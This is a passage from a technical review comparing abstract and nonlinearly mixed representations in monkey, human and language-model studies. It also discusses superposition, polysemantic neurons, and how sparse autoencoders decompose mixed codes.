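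With eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues train a decoder on three conditions from each side of a division, test it on the remaining pair, and average the accuracy over all 16 choices of that pair. For the parallelism score, they try every way of pairing conditions across the division and keep the highest average cosine.

The two measures usually agree, but not always. If the coding directions are parallel but the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions, noise will cause the decoder to misclassify them. Generalization can also fail if two variables have overlapping coding directions. A change of context then shifts the activity partly along the direction of the decoded variable, which can put both test patterns on the same side of the decoder's boundary.

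### Abstract variables in monkeys and people

Bernardi and colleagues applied these measures to two monkeys that saw one of four images per trial and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the context switched without warning, and the correct action for every image reversed. After seeing one or more images in the new context, the monkeys responded better than chance to images they had not yet seen there. They had apparently inferred that all the rules had changed.

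Context, reward and action together define eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Each split, called a balanced dichotomy, defines a possible two-valued variable. Three of these variables are context, reward and action, and most of the others have no obvious name.

The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and in two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Just before an image appeared, linear decoders could read most of the 35 dichotomies in every area. The decoders' average accuracy, which the team calls shattering dimensionality, was 70–75%. Very few dichotomies were in an abstract format. The ones that generalized best were variables that a person who knew the task would have named: context and the previous trial's reward in all three areas, and the previous action in the two prefrontal areas.

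The abstract variables did not depend on specialized neurons. When the researchers simulated a box-shaped code with the same generalization for the three variables, its shattering dimensionality was clearly lower than that of the real neurons. So the real codes were not perfect boxes, and resembled the distorted square more than the undistorted one.

After an image appeared, average accuracy over the 35 dichotomies rose to 88–89%, but context lost its abstract format in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A decoder trained on all conditions could still identify context there about 90% of the time, but one tested on conditions left out of its training performed at chance. This loss is the study's best support for the worry about computation near a decision. The monkeys had to combine the image with the context at about this time, and Bernardi and colleagues suspect that nonlinear mixing caused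 the change. They could not check because the interval between the appearance of image and action information was too short to analyze.

Before the image appeared, generalization for context was lower on trials that the monkeys got wrong than on correct trials, by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and about 7 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding dropped by an estimated 5 to 7 points, but these estimates had much wider margins of error and the drops were not significant. The monkeys' errors might have come from a change in the format of the context information, but the data do not rule out some loss of information as well.

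Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, gave a similar task to 17 people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. Participants pressed "left" or "right" for each of four images and earned 25 or 5 cents for a correct answer (described in Courellis 2025, a dissertation that includes the study). Every 15 to 32 trials, the context changed and all the correct answers reversed. The team kept 36 of 42 sessions and counted a session as one with inference if, just after the first error in a new context, the participant was reliably right about the next image not yet seen in that context.

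The hippocampus represented context in an abstract format only in sessions with inference, and not on error trials. The format was similar whether participants worked out the rules by trial and error or learned them from spoken instructions. None of the other areas showed it, including the medial frontal cortex. *The shape of our thoughts*, by members of the team, notes that this differs from the monkey results, and that the monkeys had trained extensively before the recordings began, so the earlier study could not show how the code changes as an individual learns. The human recordings do show this, but they link the format to successful inference without establishing that one causes the other.

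*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026) covers 3,109 neurons from 16 patients who answered questions about pairs of pictures. Largely separate groups of neurons responded to the pictures (content) and to the question (context), and only 50 neurons represented specific combinations of the two.

Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024), in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, trained two monkeys to judge whether two displays of 1, 3 or 9 dots, shown a second apart, had the same number. After another second, a colored square showed whether "same" meant releasing a bar or holding it, so the monkeys could not prepare a movement while they were deciding.

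The team recorded 691 neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. While the dots were visible, the population encoded the numbers together with their order. A decoder trained to read the first number could not read the second, so the code for number was not abstract with respect to order. The exact sequence of numbers could be decoded most accurately during the second display. In the following delay, the population lost much of this detail and represented "same" or "different" in a low-dimensional part of its activity. A decoder trained on this judgment with two of the numbers also performed well above chance on the third. Of the 117 neurons selective for the decision, 68 were selective for no other variable the team tested.

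In this task, the code that is hardest to describe came before the decision and was followed by a variable that can be described in two words. In neural networks, "near the decision" could therefore refer to either stage, and a single layer might not represent both.

### The same test in language models

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, June 2026) adapted the human task to text. Four invented words, such as "baf" and "zir", replaced the images. Each line of the prompt except the last gave one trial's word, correct response ("left" or "right") and payment ($25 or $5). The last line contained only a word, and the model's answer was whichever of "left" and "right" it scored higher. Two contexts alternated without warning every 15 to 32 trials, and each switch reversed the correct response to every word.

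Unlike in the human version, the record in the prompt always showed the correct response, whatever the model had predicted. The model's own mistakes never appeared, so it could detect a switch only from a response that contradicted earlier lines.

Zeng and Wang tested 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in 30 sessions each. They classified sessions by the same criterion as Courellis and colleagues. Inference occurred in 16.2% of the models' sessions and was more common in larger models. In the sessions with inference, accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial after a switch and rose to about 80% on the next word that had not yet appeared in the new context.

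The researchers examined the code using activity from the position just before the response. They grouped the trials by context, response and payment into eight conditions and tested all 35 balanced dichotomies. They left out the embedding output, which mainly reflects token identity, and the last layer, where the need to score the vocabulary constrains the activity. Their results therefore cover most of the late layers but not the final step before the output.

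Among the named variables, context differed most clearly between sessions with and without inference. Averaged over depth, its generalization score was 0.58 without inference and 0.67 with it, and its parallelism score rose from 0.47 to 0.55. The response became easier to decode in sessions with inference, but its directions became less parallel. The payment became less abstract on both measures. Successful inference therefore did not come with a more abstract code for every variable, and the variable closest to the output was not the one that became more abstract.

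Zeng and Wang then tested whether the code for context carried over from some of the invented words to others, as the task requires. They divided each model's remaining layers into lower, middle and higher thirds. Word identity could be decoded almost perfectly in all three, whether or not the model made the inference. Context became more abstract with depth and was clearest in the higher third. A decoder trained there to read context from two of the words correctly identified the context for the other two 81% of the time in sessions without inference and 92% in sessions with it. The parallelism score rose from 0.45 to 0.53. In the mouse example, $g = 0.55$ would give a score of 0.53, so the late layers combined substantial interactions with good generalization.

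Model size may explain part of the difference between sessions. Larger models produced more of the sessions with inference, and context was also easier to decode in larger models. Comparing trials within the sessions with inference avoids most of this problem. In those sessions, the models' code for context was less abstract on trials they got wrong, especially as measured by the parallelism score.

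Zeng and Wang also changed the models in two ways. One was to train them to predict responses and payments in new sessions of the task, with invented words that did not appear in the test. The other, which they call GeoStruct, was to adjust the models only so that a change in context, response or payment would move activity in the same direction whatever the other two variables were, without training them to predict anything.

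| Models | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the first inference trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16.2% | 45% |
| Trained on the task | 76.1% | 77% |
| Trained only for parallel directions | 43.2% | 63% |

Training on the task raised the parallelism score of context from 0.48 to 0.64, although the training did not reward parallel directions. This shows that the parallel format develops along with the ability to do the task, but it does not show which depends on the other.

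GeoStruct is the more direct test, and it showed that a more abstract code helped most in late layers. Applying it only to the lower third of the layers improved accuracy on the first inference trial by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The improvement was 17 points when it was applied to the middle third and 21 points when it was applied to the higher third.

However, GeoStruct sorts the training examples by their true context and correct response, which gives the model information about the task as well as a preferred geometry. Some of the improvement may come from the task information. A fairer test would supply the same labels without requiring parallel directions.

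### Linear representations and how training produces them

The parallelism score also makes precise an idea from language model research. In some models of word meaning, subtracting the vector for "queen" from "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". The linear representation hypothesis holds more generally that networks represent high-level concepts as directions, so changing one concept while leaving the others alone always moves activity in the same direction.

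This condition is stronger than being readable by a linear decoder. In the mouse example, a decoder can read "$s$ equals $c$", but it has no consistent direction across the two fruits. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) proved in *How are linear representations learned?* that a parallelism score of exactly 1 is equivalent to a standard formal version of the hypothesis. Lower scores measure how far a code falls short. A score of −1 does not satisfy the hypothesis, because the concept then has a single axis but points in opposite directions in different contexts.

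Yang and colleagues, who published their theory in July 2026, wanted to know how parallel directions become during training. They studied networks that process two concepts, such as an object's shape and its color. Let $\nu$ be the strength of the interaction between shape and color, divided by the strength of shape alone, with both measured as variance. The parallelism score of shape is then

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu}$$

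In the mouse example $\nu = g^2$, which gives the formula derived above. The inputs have a ratio of their own, $\nu_x$, and so do the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce, with $\nu_y$. For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions, the score of the hidden layer after long training is

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

For example, suppose the interaction is as strong as shape in the inputs ($\nu_x = 1$) but much weaker in the targets ($\nu_y = 1/16$). The inputs score 0 and the targets score 0.88. The square root of 1/16 is 1/4, so a single hidden layer scores 0.6. With three hidden layers, the last one scores 0.78, and its score approaches that of the targets as more layers are added. Within one network, each layer moves the score from that of the inputs toward that of the last layer. Later layers are therefore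 more abstract than earlier ones if the targets are more abstract than the inputs.

In this theory, how parallel the directions are depends heavily on the targets. If a network has to output shape and color separately, $\nu_y$ is zero and the directions become perfectly parallel. Yang and colleagues note that $\nu_y$ may not be negligible for next-token prediction. If the targets depend strongly enough on the combination of shape and color, the score for shape turns negative, and the combination, which would be "match" in the mouse's case, becomes the variable with a consistent direction across colors.

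Bernardi and colleagues had already found a small example of training targets shaping a network's code. They trained a network with two hidden layers to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Decoders could read all 35 balanced dichotomies of the digits from the second hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%, but only the two dichotomies the network had learned to report were in an abstract format.

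Nonlinear functions in real networks complicate the theory. Yang and colleagues proved that two common kinds, including ReLU and its variants, cannot increase a positive parallelism score. The proof assumes extremely wide layers and a symmetrical arrangement of the two concepts. ReLU also makes the final score depend more on the inputs and less on the targets, so perfectly separate targets no longer guarantee parallel directions.

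The team tested the effect of nonlinear functions in two trained transformers by switching them off in one layer at a time and measuring that layer's output. They showed the first, Meta's vision model DINOv3, red and blue cubes and spheres. In each of the 24 layers, removing the nonlinear function either raised the parallelism score of shape or left it unchanged. In the unaltered model, the score increased with depth, as the theory predicts for targets that are more abstract than the inputs.

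The second test used activity at the end of the residual stream in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google. The concepts were 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. Yang and colleagues subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair and compared the differences across pairs. The differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.21. Removing the nonlinear function from the last layer raised the average to 0.24, and similarity increased for all 18 concepts. They also trained a decoder on 40 of the pairs to tell the two languages apart. Its accuracy on the other 40 was 94.4% with the nonlinear function and 95.3% without it, and fell for only one concept, French to Spanish.

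The changes are small but in the predicted direction. The starting values are more informative about late layers. The decoder handled new words almost perfectly, even though a cosine similarity of 0.21 is far from the ideal of a single direction per concept. Averaging explains much of this. If differences of equal length have an average cosine similarity of 0.21 with one another, the mean of 40 of them has a similarity of about 0.43 with a new one. In a high-dimensional space, this can be enough to separate two languages, but it would not be enough to reconstruct a particular word's vector, because most of the difference between a word and its translation lies outside the shared direction.

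Yang and colleagues also looked for increasing abstraction in the visual system of macaque monkeys. They compared area V4 with the inferior temporal cortex, a later area important for recognizing objects. Using pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals, they tested two concepts, whether something is natural and whether it has limbs or legs. Parallelism scores for both were about 0.68 higher in the later area. A decoder trained to detect limbs or legs on one pair (tables and boats, or animals and fruits) and tested on the other was right 60% of the time in the later area and 37% in V4. Four categories provide limited support for a general claim, but one would expect the opposite trend if codes simply became more tangled on the way to a decision.

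### From "high-dimensional" to "illegible"

Any code for two-valued variables is a constant plus a sum of fixed vectors, one for each variable and one for each combination of variables. Three variables give seven such vectors. High dimensionality means that many of these vectors are present, however weak some may be. A code is abstract when the vectors for single variables are much stronger than the ones for combinations. A high-dimensional code can therefore still have nameable parts, although the argument against legible late layers rests on taking high dimensionality as a sign that it has none. In the mouse code at $g = 0.5$, $s$ and $c$ account for 89% of the variance.

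An abstract format also fits the assumption behind sparse dictionaries that each feature has a fixed direction. Zeng and Wang found such a format for context in the higher third of the layers, so a dictionary could in principle represent context there with one latent or a few. Dictionaries might not find variables like this in practice, because they also assume that few features are active at once.

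However, abstraction does not guarantee legibility. All these studies began with conditions researchers had defined. Testing every balanced dichotomy can reveal an abstract variable that nobody thought to name, but this works only for small tasks. Eight conditions have 35 balanced dichotomies, 16 have 6,435, and 32 have about 300 million. Language models handle far more conditions, and a search could also find variables that people cannot describe.

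A component's share of the variance may not reflect how much behavior depends on it, either. The mouse's decision to eat depends entirely on the combination of $s$ and $c$, which accounts for only the remaining 11% of the variance. Errors coincided with a weaker nonlinear part of the code in the 2013 monkey recordings, and with a less abstract code for context in the recordings of Bernardi and colleagues. Both the nonlinear and the abstract parts can matter for the same choice, since an animal may need a reliable variable before it can combine that variable with another.

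## Mixed selectivity, polysemantic neurons and superposition compared

According to premise (3), sparse dictionaries presuppose a different kind of code from the nonlinear mixtures that neuroscientists find near decisions. This premise is harder to judge because researchers have several terms for neurons that respond to many things and often treat the terms as equivalent. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, write of "mixed selectivity / polysemanticity". Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, note that people often use the term superposition for responses to combinations of features. But the terms refer to different properties of a code, which cause different problems for a sparse dictionary.

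### Rotation, overlap and interaction

Suppose a network represents two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either 0 or 1, with one neuron per feature. Rotating this code by 45° makes the neurons carry $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_2 - f_1)/\sqrt{2}$. Feature 1 alone then produces the activity (0.71, −0.71), and feature 2 alone produces (0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so they are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the network represents only two features in two dimensions. The feature directions are still perpendicular, and reversing the rotation recovers the original code.

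Networks can end up with polysemantic neurons even when they have at least one neuron per feature. Shi and colleagues describe such models, in which random starting weights tied several features to the same neuron and pressure toward sparse activity kept them there. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) also reports polysemantic neurons in trained networks with fewer features than neurons, and suggests this happens because there are many more ways to encode a computation with overlapping groups of neurons than with separate ones. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore don't show that a network has run out of dimensions.

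In superposition, a network has fewer dimensions than features to represent. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this by storing three colors in two dimensions. The colors are directions 120° apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). If only red is present, at strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The values for green and blue should be 0, and the error is interference caused by the overlap between directions. Setting negative values to zero, as ReLU does, removes the interference and recovers red exactly.

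This works less well when several colors are present. Red and green together give 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so after ReLU the right colors remain, but at half strength. Equal amounts of all three colors add up to (0, 0), the same vector as no color at all, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Superposition thus depends on sparsity, since every combination has its own vector if at most two colors are ever present.

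No change of basis can make three directions in a plane mutually perpendicular. Directions can also overlap even when there are enough dimensions for every feature, for example if a network places two features 60° apart in a plane. Rotating the plane preserves that angle, but a change of basis that also stretches the plane can make the two directions perpendicular.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce superposition. Small networks were trained to compress 20 features of decreasing importance into five dimensions and then rebuild them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, at first in pairs that pointed in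 opposite directions. The paper proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons in larger models, though such neurons can also have other causes.

The mouse code $(s, c, 0.5 \cdot sc)$, which mixes its variables nonlinearly, represents two variables in three dimensions, so it has no shortage of dimensions, and its three neurons respond to orthogonal signals. Rotating the code would make the neurons harder to describe, but the four conditions would still form a tetrahedron. No change of basis can flatten it into the square that $s$ and $c$ would form alone.

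The interaction disappears if "match" counts as a third feature with its own direction. More generally, Elhage and colleagues point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. The features can be nonlinear functions of the input, as long as the activity is a weighted sum of their directions.

A change of basis therefore removes the polysemantic neurons in the rotated code, but it cannot remove superposition or a nonlinear interaction. Superposition requires a decoder that uses sparsity to handle interference, while a nonlinear interaction requires a longer list of features.

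### Why the decoder matters

How many features a layer can hold depends on the decoder that reads them. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the activity is $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder must return each feature's value, so a linear decoder here is a weighted sum with no threshold.

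The variance of $f_1$ is $p(1-p)$, which is also its covariance with $h$. The variance of $h$ is $2p(1-p)$. The best linear decoder for $f_1$ therefore explains this share of its variance:

$$R^2 = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The result is the same for $f_2$, and making the features rarer does not improve it. A linear decoder for $f_1$ cannot filter out the negative activity when $f_2$ is active.

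A thresholded decoder can ignore it. It reads $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, and it is wrong only when both features are active and cancel out. This happens with probability $p^2$, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The decoder explains 89% of the variance when each feature is active 10% of the time and 99% when each is active 1% of the time. A low score for a linear decoder therefore does not show that a feature is missing.

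The formula also shows how much this depends on rarity. Above $p = 1/3$ the linear decoder does better, and at $p = 1/2$ the thresholded decoder explains nothing. For many task variables, $p$ is closer to $1/2$ than to $0$. In the experiments on monkeys and people, for instance, one of two contexts always applied.

With many features, the question becomes how many dimensions a layer needs. Let $n$ be the number of dimensions, $m$ the number of features and $k$ the largest number active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, compared linear decoders with sparse optimization. The latter searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that reproduce the activity. For a fixed error tolerance and ignoring constant factors, the widths are:

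| Decoder | Dimensions that are enough | Dimensions that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $k^2 \log m$ | $\dfrac{k^2}{\log k}\log\dfrac{m}{k}$ |
| Sparse optimization | $k \log\dfrac{m}{k}$ | – |

The total number of features matters little in either case, because it appears only inside a logarithm. Even with a linear decoder, a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has dimensions. The number of features active together matters more, and with a linear decoder the number of dimensions needed grows almost quadratically with it.

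The square comes from the worst case. If feature directions are random, two of them typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A decoder for one feature picks up about $k$ such overlaps, which add up to $k/\sqrt{n}$ if they all have the same sign. Keeping this total below a fixed limit requires $n$ to grow as $k^2$. Garg and colleagues proved that no arrangement of directions avoids nearly quadratic growth, and that giving the decoder a constant and an activation function such as ReLU hardly helps in the worst case.

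Usually, though, the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel, so they add up to only about $\sqrt{k/n}$. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that with random directions, a width proportional to $k \log m$ is enough with high probability for any fixed set of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for a thresholded decoder that only has to identify which features are active. With suitable directions, it can handle random sets of up to about $n/\log m$ features, but sets of only about $\sqrt{n}$ if it must succeed for every possible set.

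The difference is large at realistic sizes. An example is a model with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3 8B, and 65,536 features in random directions, where we allow an error of up to half a unit on each feature and a 1% chance of failure. The formula in the proof by Garg and colleagues then guarantees that a linear decoder can read every combination of up to 4 active features, while Vompa's formula guarantees success on a given combination of up to 31. Real decoders may do better than these guarantees, but the formulas assume random directions, which features in a language model do not have.

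These results matter for SAEs because an SAE's encoder takes one set of weighted sums and applies ReLU or keeps the largest values. Vompa therefore groups standard SAEs with linear decoders. A transformer can in principle decode more powerfully, in steps over several layers, so it could use features that overlap too much for an SAE to separate. This limit comes from the encoder, not from dictionaries in general. Klindt and colleagues cite work in which richer encoders recovered more of the true features, and Vompa proposes an SAE that repeatedly refines its first estimate. All of these widths are for storing features, and computing new features from overlapping ones can require more width.

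### What a sparse autoencoder does with a mixed code

The mouse code $(s, c, 0.5 \cdot sc)$ has only four conditions and a dimension for each term, so interference is not the main problem. Several dictionaries can describe the code accurately, and the main problem is determining which one an SAE's penalty on summed activation would favor. Klindt and colleagues note that sparse coding fixes the length of each direction, usually at 1. Otherwise, longer directions with smaller activations could reduce the penalty.

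One option is to use latents that each represent a named factor value. This takes six latents because they cannot be negative, with one for each value of $s$, one for each value of $c$, and one each for "match" and "mismatch". Three of the six are active in each condition. When $s$ and $c$ are both +1, the latents for $s = +1$ and $c = +1$ each have activation 1 and the "match" latent has activation 0.5, for a total of 2.5.

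The other option is to use one latent per condition. The latent for $s = c = +1$ points along (1, 1, 0.5), a vector of length $\sqrt{1 + 1 + 0.25} = 1.5$. An activation of 1.5 along that direction rebuilds the vector exactly, with every other latent at zero. The total activation is 1.5 for each of the four conditions.

Both dictionaries reconstruct the code perfectly, but the dictionary of conjunctions has a lower penalty, so its loss is lower. No dictionary can have a smaller penalty on this code, because a weighted sum of unit-length directions can't be longer than the sum of their activations. Reconstructing a vector of length 1.5 therefore requires activations that sum to at least 1.5. The encoder can compute these latents easily because the four condition vectors all have negative dot products with one another. A weighted sum along one of them is positive for that condition and negative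 for the rest, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero.

However, the penalty favors one latent per condition even without nonlinear mixing. For general $g$ the totals are $2 + g$ and $\sqrt{2 + g^2}$, which are 2 and 1.41 at $g = 0$, where the neurons have pure selectivity. The interaction widens the gap from 0.59 to 1. It also makes latents for $s$ and $c$ alone insufficient, since they would miss the 11% of the variance that "match" accounts for.

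The same preference appears on a larger scale. Suppose a layer represents ten two-valued variables as a sum, with a separate perpendicular direction of length 1 for each variable and no interactions. The table compares four dictionaries that reconstruct the layer's activity perfectly.

| One latent for each … | Latents | Active at once | Summed activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| value of each variable | 20 | 10 | 10 |
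| combination within each of five pairs | 20 | 5 | 7.07 |
| combination within each of two groups of five | 64 | 2 | 4.47 |
| combination of all ten | 1,024 | 1 | 3.16 |

Pairing the variables reduces the penalty by 29% without adding latents. With room for 1,024 latents, the penalty is lowest when exactly one is active at a time. A person could label each of those latents, but the result would be a list of situations, and they would have to notice that 512 of the labels have something in common to find the first variable. In the task that Zeng and Wang gave to language models, such a dictionary would have latents such as "baf in the first context", but none for context itself.

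A list of situations also generalizes poorly. If the mouse's fourth condition were missing from the training data, the SAE would have no latent for that condition, whereas latents for the factors could combine to represent it. The list would still preserve information about the variables. With a plain sum, changing one variable shifts the vector in the same way in every situation, so a second analysis could find the variables by comparing the reconstructed vectors. When interactions are strong, those shifts are no longer parallel and the comparison becomes harder.

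The calculation shows which solution the penalty favors, but a trained SAE may not reach it. It also assumes that every variable always has one of two values, both of which require activity, whereas features of text, such as "this is in Arabic", are usually absent. With 1,000 such features and ten active at once, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible combinations, too many for any dictionary to have a latent for each. It is usually better to use the limited latents for individual features, though combinations that occur often could still get their own.

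Which dictionary an SAE learns also depends on its design. TopK has no penalty on summed activation, so with $k = 3$ its training objective is the same whether the latents for the mouse code represent factors or conditions. Even a perfect reconstruction of noiseless data therefore does not show which features the network uses. With $k = 1$ or 2, of the two, only the condition dictionary can reconstruct the code.

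A conjunction can sometimes be the right feature. Klindt and colleagues point out that if a network represented "a blue triangle and a red square" by adding vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", it would get the same total for a blue square and a red triangle. To distinguish the two scenes, a network needs something more than this sum, such as vectors for "blue triangle" and "red square". Similarly, a latent for one of the mouse's four situations could describe the network faithfully if the rest of the network responds to that situation differently from the other three. Testing this requires changing the activity and observing the effect.

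### Separating computations without separating neurons

Saha and colleagues made changes of this kind to test whether a network whose neurons are mixed can still keep its computations separate. They used a criterion from neurology called double dissociation. If damage to one brain area impairs reading but not speech, and damage to another impairs speech but not reading, the two functions depend on separate mechanisms.

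Instead of areas, the researchers looked for subspaces, which are sets of directions within a network's activity. They transformed the activity and divided the result into one part for task A, one for task B and a remainder. There were three kinds of decomposition:

- Unit: each part consists of whole neurons.
- Orthogonal: the method may rotate the activity before dividing it.
- Linear: the method may also stretch it, so that the original subspaces need not be perpendicular.

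The team then ran the network with one part set to zero at every time step and measured its accuracy on both tasks. Let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the drops in accuracy on the intended tasks, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ the unintended drops on the other task. The double-dissociation index is

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) - \max(\delta_A, \delta_B)\bigr)$$

For example, if the intended drops are 60 and 50 percentage points and the unintended drops are 10 and 5, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The index uses the smaller intended drop and the larger unintended drop, so a bad result isn't averaged away by a good one.

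The main test used recurrent networks with 256 neurons, each trained on 11 tasks like those neuroscientists give animals. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that shared no computational requirements. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which squeezes each neuron's output between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers had found groups of specialized neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

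| Network | Unit | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing the neurons most associated with one task damaged the other so much that the index was zero. A more thorough search for the best set of neurons raised it only to 0.08. Rotating the activity revealed a clear separation. Much of the apparent mixing in this network was therefore like the rotated two-feature code, in which the neurons are polysemantic but the underlying directions are not hard to separate.

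A second experiment used a task closer to the decisions that motivate the argument. The team trained ten tanh networks on a task that Valerio Mante and colleagues had used in 2013 to study the prefrontal cortex. The networks received noisy evidence about motion and color, along with a context signal for which one to report. Unit and orthogonal decompositions gave an index not much above zero, while the linear decomposition gave about 0.28 when each part had 15 dimensions. Removing the motion part reduced accuracy by about 39% on motion and less than 4% on color, and removing the color part had the reverse effect. So the two subspaces overlapped even though the network had 256 dimensions available, as in the example of two directions 60° apart.

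The context task also shows that a network may not depend on a direction even when a variable can be read from it. The researchers fitted one direction for motion and another for color, which explained about 77% of the variance in motion evidence and 76% in color evidence. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percent, so the networks must have had other ways to get the same information to their output.

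A flexible enough transformation might create a separation that was not already there. To check this, Saha and colleagues refitted the linear decomposition after shuffling the correct answers, and the index fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Random transformations that stretched the activity just as much scored below 0.001. The index also stayed low, as it should, for tasks that share most of their computation and so have no separate subspaces to find. It never exceeded about 0.05 when one task was a delayed version of the other or added a context cue to it.

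The evidence from larger models is less direct, because the tests compared similarities and did not remove subspaces to see what the models could no longer do. In the next-to-last layer of the vision model Swin-Base, the researchers looked for separate subspaces for a picture's content and its artistic style, then compared each picture's nearest neighbors in the two. With whole neurons, neighbors in the style subspace were only 1.1 times as likely to share the picture's style as neighbors in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and 16 with a general linear transformation. Syntax and meaning separated similarly at every depth in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

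The method needed labels in every case. For the recurrent networks, it trained each subspace to produce the correct outputs of a named task. For vision and language models, it used pairs of inputs that matched in one property and differed in another. The study therefore shows that mixed neurons can conceal separable computations, but it gives no way to find computations that nobody has named. Even a successful split leaves 15 dimensions labeled "motion" and does not explain what happens inside them.

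### How far sparse dictionaries presuppose a different code

Premise (3) is too strong if it means that sparse dictionaries cannot represent nonlinearly mixed codes. Sparse dictionaries require activity to be a sum of fixed directions, and a mixed code meets this requirement if combinations count as features. There is also some direct evidence that real networks add features. Klindt and colleagues gave a vision transformer pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the first two activity vectors was close to the third. Photographs of a dog, a cat, and the two together gave a similar result, though the test covered only about a dozen examples.

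Sparsity is the requirement that task variables are more likely to violate. A context or rule always has some value, so a code for ten such variables must represent all ten at every moment, whether or not its neurons mix them nonlinearly. An SAE can stay sparse by learning features for combinations of values, which keeps the reconstruction accurate but makes the individual variables harder to find. This supports a weaker version of the premise, that sparse dictionaries are biased against the variables people would most like to name.

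Nonlinear mixing matters most when many variables interact at once. If every combination of values has its own unrelated pattern, the shortest description is a list of all the combinations, and each two-valued variable added doubles its length. The dictionary of 16 million latents that researchers trained on GPT-4 could list every combination of 23 such variables, but not of 24. With more than 23, an SAE would start to lose accuracy as well. The lists stay short if variables interact only in small groups, as Tye and colleagues propose for the brain.

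## How representations change with depth in language models

Premise (2) is that the late layers of trained networks resemble brain areas close to decisions. Researchers have tried to find out which layers those might be by measuring how dimensionality changes from layer to layer and testing which layers best predict activity in each part of the brain.

### A peak in the middle layers

The intrinsic dimension of a set of activity patterns is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within a small region of the set. An origami crane has an intrinsic dimension of 2, the same as the flat sheet it is folded from.

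Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between data points. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ of a given point grows roughly as $r^d$. Let $r_k$ be the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbor. Moving out to $r_{2k}$ doubles the number of points, so $(r_{2k}/r_k)^d \approx 2$, which gives

$$d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln\,(r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

A ratio of 1.41 means two dimensions, and a ratio of 1.05 means about 14. The GRIDE estimator fits a statistical version of this relation to all the points at once. Noise dominates the smallest distances and curvature distorts the largest, so researchers look for a range of $k$ where the estimate is stable. An older estimator, TwoNN, uses only each point's two nearest neighbors.

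Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the residual stream in five open models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The team recorded the stream at the last token of 20-token passages from three collections of text, 10,000 passages at a time. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, far below 4,096, and it peaked partway through every model. In four of them the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second rise near the end, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high.

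The peak in intrinsic dimension depends on what a model has learned. It was absent in untrained models and emerged gradually across published snapshots of Pythia's training. It also requires coherent text. When the researchers shuffled the words, keeping the vocabulary the same, the intrinsic dimension stayed low in all layers.

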